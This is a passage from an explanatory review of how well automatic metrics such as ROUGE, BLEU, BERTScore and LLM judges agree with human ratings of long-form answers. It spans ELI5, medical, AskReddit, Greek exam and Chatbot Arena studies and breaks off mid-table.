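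Length explains part of the system's high score. Its answers averaged 187 words, while those from a public demo of another ELI5 model averaged 59, and cutting the system's answers short lowered their ROUGE-L. If a quarter of the words in the shorter of two texts belong to the longest common subsequence, then against a 200-word reference, a 187-word answer scores 0.24 and a 59-word answer scores 0.11. This rough estimate exaggerates the difference, because a larger share of a short answer's words would usually match a long reference, but it shows how a system can raise its score by writing answers as long as people's.

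One of the paper's examples is about shielding electronics with a Faraday cage, a closed metal container. The human answer explains that the container must conduct electricity and have no gaps, and it scores 18.6. A random answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scores 19.4. A model's answer, which keeps repeating how expensive the protection is, scores highest at 24.8.

In one test, ROUGE-L did match human judgments. When random passages replaced the Wikipedia passages that the system had looked up, the score barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers also saw little difference, preferring the answers based on the original passages 40% of the time and those based on random ones 33%. The system was evidently ignoring the passages, possibly because at least 81% of the validation questions were paraphrased in the training data.

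### What experts preferred in 2023

The volunteers in that study were mostly computer science students, who had trouble judging whether answers about history or biology were correct. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) therefore hired people with degrees in seven fields. These experts compared pairs of answers to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" and a history forum, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In some pairs, a 2022 version of GPT-3 had written one answer and a Reddit user the other. The judgment counts in the table are derived from the number of questions and experts in each field.

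| Field | Experts | Judgments | Preferred GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 65% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Biology | 3 | 30 | 53% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| History | 3 | 45 | 24% |

The paper reports that experts preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time, but that figure weights each field equally. Over all 145 judgments, the share is 54%. The result for law comes from one person's judgments of ten pairs. History stands out more clearly, probably because its questions were the most complex and its human answers averaged 356 words, much longer than GPT-3's.

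The experts also had to explain each choice. In a sample of 50 explanations, 36 mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 20 in a sample from crowdworkers who had judged other answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that consults web pages. Experts cited completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. One question was why people go bald on top of the head first. GPT-3's answer named a hormone and sun exposure, while the Reddit answer described one theory, about scalp tension. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that both answers left out genetics. If the Reddit answer had been the reference, an overlap score would have given no credit for the extra cause.

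Both groups most often decided between answers based on how easy each was to understand. An overlap score can reflect this only indirectly, when the reference is clear and the response copies its wording.

Xu and colleagues then measured how often various metrics gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. They used their experts' judgments and two older sets of human judgments, one from WebGPT and one from Krishna and colleagues. BLEURT is a language model trained to rate how well a text matches a reference. The "trained model" learned from WebGPT's human preferences and uses no reference.

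| Metric | Experts | WebGPT, person and model | WebGPT, two models | Krishna, person and model | Krishna, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 129 | 637 | 1,923 | 419 | 370 |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 52% | 54% | 42% | 56% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| Trained model | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |

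WebGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time and the experts 80%, so there was plenty of room for a better metric. ROUGE's 53% on the largest set is probably better than chance, but only slightly, and choosing the longer answer worked better. Its 43% on the pairs from Krishna and colleagues is significantly worse than chance, and always choosing the human answer there would have been right 81% of the time.

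The length rule looks strongest on the experts' judgments, but its score there includes history questions. The scores for ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT leave them out because they had no second human answer to use as a reference. Historians usually preferred the human answers, which were also much longer, so including history probably inflates the length rule's score.

ROUGE was no better at finding the more factual answer. It matched human judgments on 46% of WebGPT's pairs, and on 40% and 51% of the two sets from Krishna and colleagues. QAFactEval, a metric that checks an answer against the documents it should be based on, reached 69% on the WebGPT pairs. It needs reliable documents, but it checks for contradictions, while ROUGE only counts shared words.

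### Doctors' answers to medical questions

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models often rambled or made mistakes that newer ones avoid. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on more recent answers to patients' questions and gave the metrics better references. Most questions have at least two reference answers by medical professionals, although those in the Chinese collection MedDialog have only one. Questions about skin conditions and wounds come with photographs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered the questions, except in LiveQA, where the answers came from systems in a 2017 competition.

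Dermatologists graded the English answers about skin, and specialists in surgery and emergency medicine graded those about wounds. They could see the references but were free to disagree with them. The table shows Spearman correlations with their overall grades and, for Chinese, with grades for factual consistency. For metrics that can combine references in several ways, the table gives the figure for the best match. The last two rows are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade an answer. These two were also given the references.

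| Metric | Skin, English | Wounds, English | LiveQA, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| ΔBLEU | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
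| BLEURT | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In English, ROUGE scores correlate weakly but mostly positively with human judgments, and BERTScore is competitive with the LLM judges on two of the three collections. Its best result is on LiveQA, whose answers came from 2017 systems. That fits earlier evidence from chatbots that similarity scores do better when many responses are poor. On the wounds collection, where all the answers came from newer models, both LLM judges do clearly better than BERTScore.

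Overlap scores look better in the Chinese results, where ROUGE-2 did slightly better than GPT-4o on skin questions. However, the English graders were instructed to assess medical quality, while the Chinese grader, who had medical training but was not practising, was instructed to assess whether each answer was consistent with the references. The Chinese grades therefore measured agreement with a reference rather than the quality of the advice, as the human grades did for Lin's DUC summaries.

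ROUGE-2 also has a technical advantage in Chinese. The scoring software splits Chinese text into single characters, and many Chinese words are two characters long, so ROUGE-2 comes close to matching whole words. ROUGE-L matches single characters that appear in the same order, even with gaps between them, so many of its matches must be accidental. This probably explains why the two scores are so far apart, at 0.41 and 0.12.

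Yim and colleagues also report how often each metric correctly identified the winner or a tie. BERTScore was right on only 29% of the LiveQA pairs, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. Much of this gap arises because any difference below 0.05 counted as a tie and BERTScore's values usually lie close together, so the correlations are a fairer comparison.

### What a judge learns from a reference

Yim and colleagues gave the LLM judges zero to three references to test how much they help. The figures are averages of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations for the English answers.

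| Judge and questions | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Giving the judges a single doctor's answer as a reference more than doubled both judges' correlations with human judgments on skin questions. One reference therefore contains a lot of information about which answers are good, even though ROUGE-L reached a correlation of only 0.23 using all the references. A judge can take the likely diagnosis from the reference and accept an answer that gives it in different words.

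Adding more references kept helping on wound questions but not on skin questions. The researchers suggest that the skin references varied too much, sometimes giving several different answers to the same question. A judge given three conflicting diagnoses may accept almost any answer. The researchers did not repeat the test with ROUGE or BLEU, so the results do not show how many references those scores would need.

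They did check how well one expert's answer scores against the others. For the wound questions, they compared one held-out reference with the remaining two, and GPT-4o's answer with all three. In English, the expert's answer had a ROUGE-L of 0.435 and GPT-4o's had 0.450. In Chinese, the scores were 0.225 and 0.496. Yet experts accepted 97.5% of each other's answers, while GPT-4o's average grades were 0.86 out of 1 in English and 0.66 in Chinese.

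GPT-4o had one more reference to match than the doctors did, which may explain the small gap in English but hardly the large one in Chinese. The doctors scored lower than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, just as people on Reddit had scored lower than a weaker model four years earlier. Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge did not solve this problem, because GPT-4o as a judge also scored its own answers higher than the experts', 0.61 to 0.55 in English.

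### Ocean science, botany and statistics

Smaller studies in other subjects found even weaker correlations. da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira had four models answer 50 questions in Portuguese about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. Three native speakers rated each answer for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. The Spearman correlation with the correctness ratings was 0.04 for ROUGE-L, −0.04 for BLEU and 0.03 for BERTScore. When GPT-4o judged the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the human ratings for correctness and 0.38 for completeness.

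The raters gave nearly every answer high marks for correctness, with averages between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5, which left little variation for any metric to track. Comparing the models is more informative. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-L, 0.50, but the lowest rating for completeness, 3.95. Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, had the highest ratings on all four qualities despite having the lowest ROUGE-L, 0.39.

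The prompt asked for one short sentence, but Sabiá-3 often wrote more. Raters liked the extra detail, and they weren't asked to judge whether answers followed the length instruction. If a developer cares about that instruction, ROUGE-L's higher score for GPT-4o is not obviously a mistake.

The paper also describes a model that was asked where a certain offshore well was and answered that the text did not say, although the reference placed it in Mossoró, Brazil. The LLM judge gave this answer full marks. Its BERTScore was about 0.59, which was a warning sign because the models' averages in the same study were between 0.78 and 0.81. The paper nevertheless calls 0.59 comparatively high and presents the case as a serious error that BERTScore missed.

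Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, studied five small models' solutions to 50 statistics problems. Human graders, including doctoral students in statistics, marked the final answer, the steps and the reasoning. The Kendall correlation with the weighted mark was 0.10 for BLEU, 0.08 for a sentence-embedding score and 0.02 for BERTScore. Three LLM judges given the reference solution had correlations of 0.30 to 0.54. BLEU ordered about 55% of pairs as the graders did, compared with 51% for BERTScore and 65% to 77% for the LLM judges.

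Both difficulties in the burn example are worse in mathematics. In one problem, the reference gives a probability of 0.375 and the model gives 3/8, which are equal but have little in common as strings of characters. Correct and incorrect solutions also share much of their standard vocabulary and notation, and the error may be a single digit. The judges made mistakes too, and one gave 3.5 out of 5 for correctness to a solution whose answer was 0.0519 when the right answer was 0.25.

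*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU, ROUGE, exact match and BERTScore with expert ratings of botanical answers for accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and terminology. Here too, the scores were often wrong for answers that paraphrased, used specialist terms or left something out, and some answers with critical factual errors scored high.

### Closed questions, where overlap works

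Overlap scores fail on some kinds of long answer but not others. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate the correctness and informativeness of seven language models' answers to three kinds of question. WikiEval asks factual questions about Wikipedia pages. ASQA's questions are factual but ambiguous, so a good answer covers several readings. ANTIQUE contains open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

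| Metric | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with detailed criteria | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did at least as well as an LLM judge. The researchers attribute this to closed questions, where a correct answer has to contain particular facts. Names, dates and technical terms have few synonyms, so an answer that shares them with the reference is more likely to be correct. The same may be partly true of law exam answers. WikiEval has only 50 questions, but the correlation was positive for all seven models, ranging from 0.44 to 0.75.

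The paper presents these figures as averages over the seven models, but the ANTIQUE figures cannot be averages, because the models' separate correlations average 0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.02 for BERTScore. The published values are probably correlations over the pooled answers of all the models. If so, the two scores were nearly useless for comparing answers from the same model, and they also tended to be higher for models that people liked less.

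Length may be the reason. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers grew longer, the opposite of what happened on ELI5. The two findings are compatible if ROUGE-L mainly rewards answers that are about as long as the reference. The ELI5 references were long, and systems scored higher by writing more. When the reference is short, a longer answer loses precision. LLM judges, by contrast, were less likely than people to give long answers low scores.

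Exact match, a much cruder method than ROUGE-L, did well on ASQA. Each ASQA question comes with a list of short correct answers, and exact match checks whether they appear in the response. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.41, nearly the same as the 0.42 for GPT-4o with a simpler grading prompt. Common words don't raise the score, and a wrong date lowers it as much as a missing one. Exact match would still miss a stray "not", and someone has to decide in advance which short answers a good response must contain. This is feasible for a question like "When did the war end?" but not for one like "Why do people go to war?".

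## Opinion questions from AskReddit, 2026: detecting relevance without ranking systems

AskReddit is a Reddit forum for questions that have no correct answer anyone could write down in advance, such as "You're in charge of renaming Earth. What's the new name?" A score could still be useful for checking whether a response answers such a question at all, or whether one model's answers are better than another's. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested these two uses separately and found that embedding similarity was very good at recognizing answers to the question but could hardly tell five models apart.

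The researchers sampled 15,000 of the 25,000 most-commented posts from September 2025. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. All five had finished training months before the posts appeared, so they could not have memorized the replies. The researchers then dropped every question on which any model refused or mentioned being an AI, which left 11,528.

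The references were people's direct replies to each question, with a median of 14 and a mean of 56 per question. If answers fell into five equally common types, as in the earlier coverage model, 14 replies would include the right type 96% of the time. A shortage of references should therefore matter less here than in the chatbot studies, although a question asking for a new name for Earth has far more than five types of answer. The researchers used the best match among the replies for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and the average similarity over all the replies for sentence embeddings.

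### Random pairing and Cohen's d

As the random answers on ELI5 showed, a score means little unless we know what an irrelevant answer would get. Krishnappa and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's answers, pairing every question with the same model's answer to a different question. The shuffled answers have the same lengths and style as the real ones, so if the real answers score higher on average, the difference must come from how well their content fits the question.

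The researchers expressed the differences as Cohen's d, which compares the size of a difference with how much it varies. Let Dᵢ be the difference between two scores on question i, such as the score of the real answer minus the score of the shuffled one. Then

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of } D_i}$$

This is the version of d for paired data. It is more informative here than a significance test because, with 11,528 questions, even a d of 0.02 would be statistically significant. If the differences follow a normal distribution, d also gives the share of questions on which the side with the higher average score wins. A d of 2 corresponds to 98% of questions, 0.8 to 79%, and 0.1 to 54%.

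### Results for five models

The table gives average scores out of 100. MoverScore represents words as vectors and measures how far the words of one text would have to move to turn into the words of the other. It can be negative. The sentence embeddings come from MPNet, a model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings.

| Score | Range across the five models | Random pairing | Largest d between two models | The same, adjusted for length |
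|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 | under 0.14 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 | – |
| BERTScore, precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore, F | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Sentence embeddings | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | under 0.1 | – |

A random answer to the wrong question scores about three quarters as high on BLEU-1 as a real answer. That gap is still several times larger than the gap between the best and worst models. The order of the models also depends on how one combines the references. If one takes the best match, Falcon3 comes first on BLEU-1 and Qwen2.5 second, but if one averages over all replies, Llama 3.1 comes first and Qwen2.5 last.

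Sentence embeddings separate real answers from random ones far more clearly, with a d of about 2. But the five models' averages lie within 0.6 points of each other, and every pair of models differs by a d of less than 0.1. BERTScore precision separates real answers from random ones less well, with a d of about 0.8, but seems to distinguish the models much better. Its largest d between two models, 0.63, would mean that one beats the other on 74% of questions.

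### A ranking by length

BERTScore precision ranks the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. Qwen2.5 comes first with an average of 12 words, followed by Falcon3 with 15, Mistral with 27, Granite 3.1 with 32, and Llama 3.1 with 33.

Precision falls with every word of the response that has no close match in the reference. Qwen2.5 answered "I was on Facebook" to a question about the last site used before Reddit, and someone on Reddit probably gave almost the same reply. Llama 3.1 named park ranger as the least stressful job and added two sentences of reasons. If someone on Reddit had replied "Park ranger", it would match the beginning of Llama's answer, but the reasons would lower the answer's precision.

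To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of all five models' answers together,

$$\text{score}_i = a + b \cdot \text{words}_i + e_i$$

and then compared the models on the remainders eᵢ. They used a single line because fitting one for each model would have made every model's average remainder zero and erased all the differences between them. After this adjustment, the largest d for precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

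If short answers really are better on AskReddit, the adjustment removes a real difference in quality along with the effect of length. But the shuffled answers suggest that quality is not the main reason the models score differently. These answers respond to the wrong questions, so their quality as answers cannot raise their scores, yet BERTScore precision puts the models in the same order. On a rescaled version of the score, Qwen2.5 leads Llama 3.1 by 10 points with real answers and by about 8 with shuffled ones, so most of its lead has nothing to do with how well it answers the question.

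MoverScore is the only metric in the table whose largest d hardly changes after the adjustment. Krishnappa and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems really differ, but the difference need not be in quality. Nearly half of Qwen2.5's lead over Granite 3.1 on MoverScore remains when the answers are shuffled, so part of the lead probably reflects style.

### Why unrelated text gets 85%

In this study, a BERTScore of 85% is barely better than the 84% that random answers get. Random answers score this high partly because the vectors BERTScore uses tend to point in similar directions whatever the words mean. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found an average of roughly 0.6 in most layers of the language model GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer.

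Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three, that have unusually large values. In the final layer of a model called XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose every word's vector is the sum of a component of length c that all words share and a component of length s that is specific to the word and at right angles to everything else. The cosine between two unrelated words is then

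$$\cos = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2}$$

If the shared component is twice as long as the specific one, this is 0.8.

BERTScore pairs each word with its closest match, which raises the score further. In the AskReddit study, choosing the best of many replies raised it again.

The developers of the metric, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, noticed the narrow range and offered a remedy called baseline rescaling. They made a million pairs of random sentences from web pages, took the average score b of these pairs, and defined the rescaled score as

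$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

After rescaling, a typical pair of unrelated sentences scores 0 and identical texts still score 1. The AskReddit figures imply a baseline b of about 0.82. Rescaling turns Mistral's 85.6% into 21.1% and the random answers' 84.3% into 13.8%, which widens the gap from 1.3 points to 7.3.

Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but no more informative. It multiplies every difference by about 5.5 and the noise by the same factor, so rankings, correlations with human ratings and Cohen's d don't change. Zhang and colleagues say they intended rescaling only to improve readability. They explain on the software's PyPI page that with RoBERTa, the language model they use for English, good and bad examples get very similar scores even when BERTScore ranks them correctly.

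The rescaled zero can still mislead when there are many references. Random answers score close to 0 when scores are averaged over all the replies to a question, but between 12% and 18% when only the best match is used, because each added reply gives an irrelevant answer another chance to match something. A fixed baseline from single sentence pairs doesn't account for this effect. Shuffling the answers does so without extra data, which is a good reason to follow Krishnappa and colleagues' advice to report a random baseline next to every score.

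A score with a narrow range can still rank responses correctly, but crowding among the vectors behind it can prevent this. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the similarities between words in one late layer of BERT depended almost entirely on a single dimension. When they removed it, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how crowding affects comparisons of whole sentences, using 19 ways of comparing vectors on 19 models. The best alternative to cosine raised the average Spearman correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 in the nine models whose vectors varied mainly along a few dimensions, but by only 0.001 in the other ten. The tests covered tasks such as recognizing paraphrases but not judging answers, so they show only that cosine can miss some of the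 similarity in meaning that the vectors contain.

### An explanation from training

Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that contrastive training explains both why sentence embeddings recognize relevant answers so well and why they fail to separate the models that wrote them. This training, used for embedding models such as MPNet, pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. Five answers on the same topic should therefore lie close together and far from an answer about something else. BERTScore's vectors are not trained this way, so they may preserve more of the differences between the answers.

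Contrastive training could plausibly explain why sentence embeddings separate the models less well than BERTScore, but the study did not test this. MPNet also differs from BERTScore in comparing whole texts rather than words. After adjusting for length, BERTScore separates the models about as poorly as sentence embeddings do, which leaves little difference for contrastive training to explain. MoverScore, whose vectors also lack such training, is better evidence for the hypothesis.

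A proper test would compare models that differ only in whether they had contrastive training. It should also measure how their vectors are spread, because training does not fully determine this. Parupudi found two exceptions to the usual pattern. E5-Mistral has crowded vectors despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT has well-spread vectors without it. In both cases, the spread of the vectors, not the type of training, predicted whether another measure would beat cosine.

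### Were the models equally good?

A score that doesn't distinguish between five models has failed only if the models actually differ. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings of the answers and no independent ranking of the models. But they used three LLM judges, from Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company 01.AI, to grade the answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5. The judges graded how directly an answer addressed the question and how well it reflected the views in the replies.

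All three judges clearly separated real answers from shuffled ones. Real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance and shuffled ones averaged 1.2, which gives a d of more than 3. For how well the answers reflected the replies, d was between 2.0 and 2.4.

But the judges also had trouble separating the models. On how well the answers reflected the replies, the largest d between two models was 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge. On relevance it was 0.40 to 0.57, but the order of the models again followed length. The judges gave higher grades to models with longer answers, whereas BERTScore precision favored the shortest. Someone choosing a model by BERTScore precision would therefore tend to pick one that the judges rated less relevant.

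The three judges agreed strongly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for reflecting the replies. But these values cover real and shuffled answers together, so half of the items were easy to grade. The judges could reach high agreement just by giving every shuffled answer a rating of 1. The high alpha is therefore weak evidence that they agree on which of two relevant answers is better, which a ranking of models depends on.

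The models may have been close in quality, since they are similar in size and an answer of under 50 words to a casual question gives a stronger model little room to do better. If so, the tiny differences in the embedding scores are correct. The study therefore does not prove that sentence embeddings cannot rank models, but it does show that BERTScore precision can produce a convincing ranking that comes mostly from the length of the answers. Testing whether any of these scores can detect a difference in quality requires models known to differ widely in quality.

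### Greek exams and a wider gap between models

A study of Greek school exams comes closer to such a test, although its questions have right answers. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) gave four models questions from the entrance exams for selective public schools and from the national university entrance exams. The researchers scored 221 and 891 open-ended answers using BERTScore against the official or published solution, and using an LLM judge, Gemma 3, which was also given the solution and marked answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The table shows the averages as percentages.

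| Model | School exams, BERTScore | School exams, judge | University exams, BERTScore | University exams, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B, adapted to Greek | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |

The judge's averages spread over 39 points on the school exams and 45 on the university exams, while BERTScore's spread over only 4 and 3. On the school exams, BERTScore still put the four models in the same order as the judge, which would happen by chance one time in 24. On the university exams, BERTScore ranked the judge's best model last and the judge's worst model second.

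The judge sometimes gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort, and nobody checked its marks against human grades. But the model it rated weakest, Llama, also did worst on the closed questions in the university exams. A program can mark those without a judge, and Llama was right 49% of the time, compared with 66% for Qwen3 and 73% for Gemma. BERTScore still put Llama above Qwen3, so here it missed a real gap.

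Kyriazi and colleagues say that BERTScore "over-reports" Llama's performance because it gives 65.7% where the judge gives 30.8%, but this treats the two percentages as if they were on the same scale. A BERTScore of 65.7% does not mean that two thirds of an answer is right, and without a random baseline we can't tell what a useless answer would have scored. The score also can't be compared with the 85% on AskReddit, because BERTScore's level depends on the language model that supplies the vectors, and PyPI lists RoBERTa as the default for English and multilingual BERT for Greek. The order in which BERTScore ranks the models is a fairer basis for criticism, and on the university exams that order is poor enough to justify it.

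### On topic and wrong

One of the school exam problems shows how an answer can be relevant and still deserve no marks. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia enough to double hers, which leaves him with three more than she has. The question is how many each had at first. The correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia, but Llama answered 15 and 12, the numbers after the gift. Both numbers therefore appear in the reference solution, along with the two names and the word "candies". Llama's answer got a BERTScore of 0.71, higher than its average of 0.66 for mathematics problems in these exams.

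The judge gave it 0, though its explanation was partly wrong. According to the explanation, 15 and 12 satisfied none of the problem's conditions, but they add up to 27 and differ by 3.

A d of 2 on the shuffled-answer test shows that sentence embeddings can separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones. Embedding similarity is therefore a reasonable way to catch a model that has stopped responding to the question, for instance because a software error has sent it the wrong text. Answers that pass this check are relevant but may still be false, unhelpful or worse than another model's. If someone asks for the least stressful job, "air traffic controller" is on topic and may well lie as close to the human replies as "park ranger" does. It is much harder to reject than a shuffled answer, which is usually about something else entirely.

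## Chatbot Arena: BLEU against references from strong models

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. BLEU predicted these votes surprisingly well when strong language models wrote the references. In *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), it gave the higher score to the preferred response in 74.2% of pairs. ROUGE had done so for only 50% to 58% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 53% of WebGPT's pairs of long answers.

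### References from nine models

The votes come from a public collection of 33,000 conversations. Chang and colleagues removed ties and pairs in which the prompt or either response had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 of the remaining pairs and dropped 100 that did not fit their subject categories.

These prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers used nine language models to write them. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The weakest was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 pairs with references from all nine.

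The table shows how often each method picked the response that people had voted for. The two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, use no reference.

| Method | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
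| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| 27B reward model | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. The lower figure would put it behind the smaller reward model. Either way, BLEU with five references comes within 4 percentage points of the larger model. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU's lead over the length rule is too large to be chance, but the gap between BLEU and the reward models could be chance.

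Each pair has only one person's vote, so the data cannot show how often a second person would have agreed. If two people would agree on 75% of these pairs, the formula used earlier for the Reddit labelers implies that a perfect metric would match a single vote about 85% of the time.

With a single Claude reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the votes about as often as BLEU did, so BLEU's good result has more to do with the references and the pairs than with BLEU itself. Chang and colleagues also put the BLEU and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average agreed with people more often than either score alone, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes.

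### References that are too long

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the study, but its references worked less well than Claude's. Chang and colleagues think this is because Gemini's references were too long. They were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. BLEU agreed with people less often when references and responses differed more in length (Pearson correlation −0.78). If this correlation covers the nine reference models, as it appears to, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.24, so length clearly matters, but how much is uncertain.

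The researchers suggest that long texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which drown out the useful signal. However, BLEU's precision divides by the number of n-grams in the response, so extra text in the reference cannot lower it. A more likely cause is the brevity penalty. Suppose two responses have c₁ and c₂ words, with c₁ < c₂, and both are shorter than a reference of r words. The ratio of their penalties is

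$$\frac{BP_2}{BP_1} = e^{\,r\left(\frac{1}{c_1} - \frac{1}{c_2}\right)}$$

This ratio grows exponentially with the length of the reference. For responses of 100 and 125 words, the longer one has an advantage of 1.4 to 1 when the reference is 1.6 times their average length, and 2.8 to 1 when it is 4.5 times their average length. In the second case, the shorter response can win only if its precision is 2.8 times as high, so BLEU comes close to simply choosing the longer response. This fits the result for Gemini, which lies between those for the length rule and for Claude.

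The brevity penalty is useful when the reference has a suitable length. When Chang and colleagues tested precision and the brevity penalty separately, neither matched human judgments nearly as often as the full score. Precision alone favors short, incomplete responses, while the brevity penalty alone ignores content and favors longer responses up to the reference's length. Together, they favor responses that cover about as much as the reference in similar words.

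### Matching facts and matching format

One user asked for the world population in 2000, answered in both Ukrainian and English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as about 6.1 billion. One response also labeled its answers by language and gave 6.1 billion, and it had a BLEU score of 0.18. The other gave 6.955 billion and scored 0.10. People preferred the first response.

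Chang and colleagues offer this as evidence that BLEU can capture both facts and format. It can, but it gives the population figure no more weight than any other word. If the better response had said 7.1 billion in one of its answers, it would have lost at most one matching word, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams. BLEU works here because the better response resembles the reference in several ways. If the two responses had differed only in the number, their scores would have been much closer.

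In another prompt, the user asked the model to decide whether some financial advice was fraudulent and to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent. The one in JSON scored 8.7 out of 100, while the one in ordinary sentences scored 2.7. Punctuation and field names contributed to the gap, appropriately in this case, because the user had asked for them.

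### Mathematics and writing

For a larger test, Chang and colleagues used 18,219 pairs with a single Claude reference for each prompt. They had a language model sort the prompts into six subject areas. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, which made up about one sixth of the pairs. The researchers think the main reason is that equal expressions can be written differently, as 0.375 and 3/8 were in the statistics problems. The tokenizer may also have handled equations badly.

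BLEU came closest to the reward models on code and writing. The result for writing is surprising because the one-to-many problem should be severe for stories and role-play. But a small gap doesn't mean BLEU was accurate, and it may have been small partly because the reward models were less accurate on writing too. The writing category also included summaries and edits, where the prompt limits what a good response can say.

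### More references or better ones

BLEU's agreement with the votes rose as the researchers added references, up to five. They take this as a sign that BLEU benefits from more references, but the test changed the models that wrote them at the same time:

| Number of references | Models |
|---|---|
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 |
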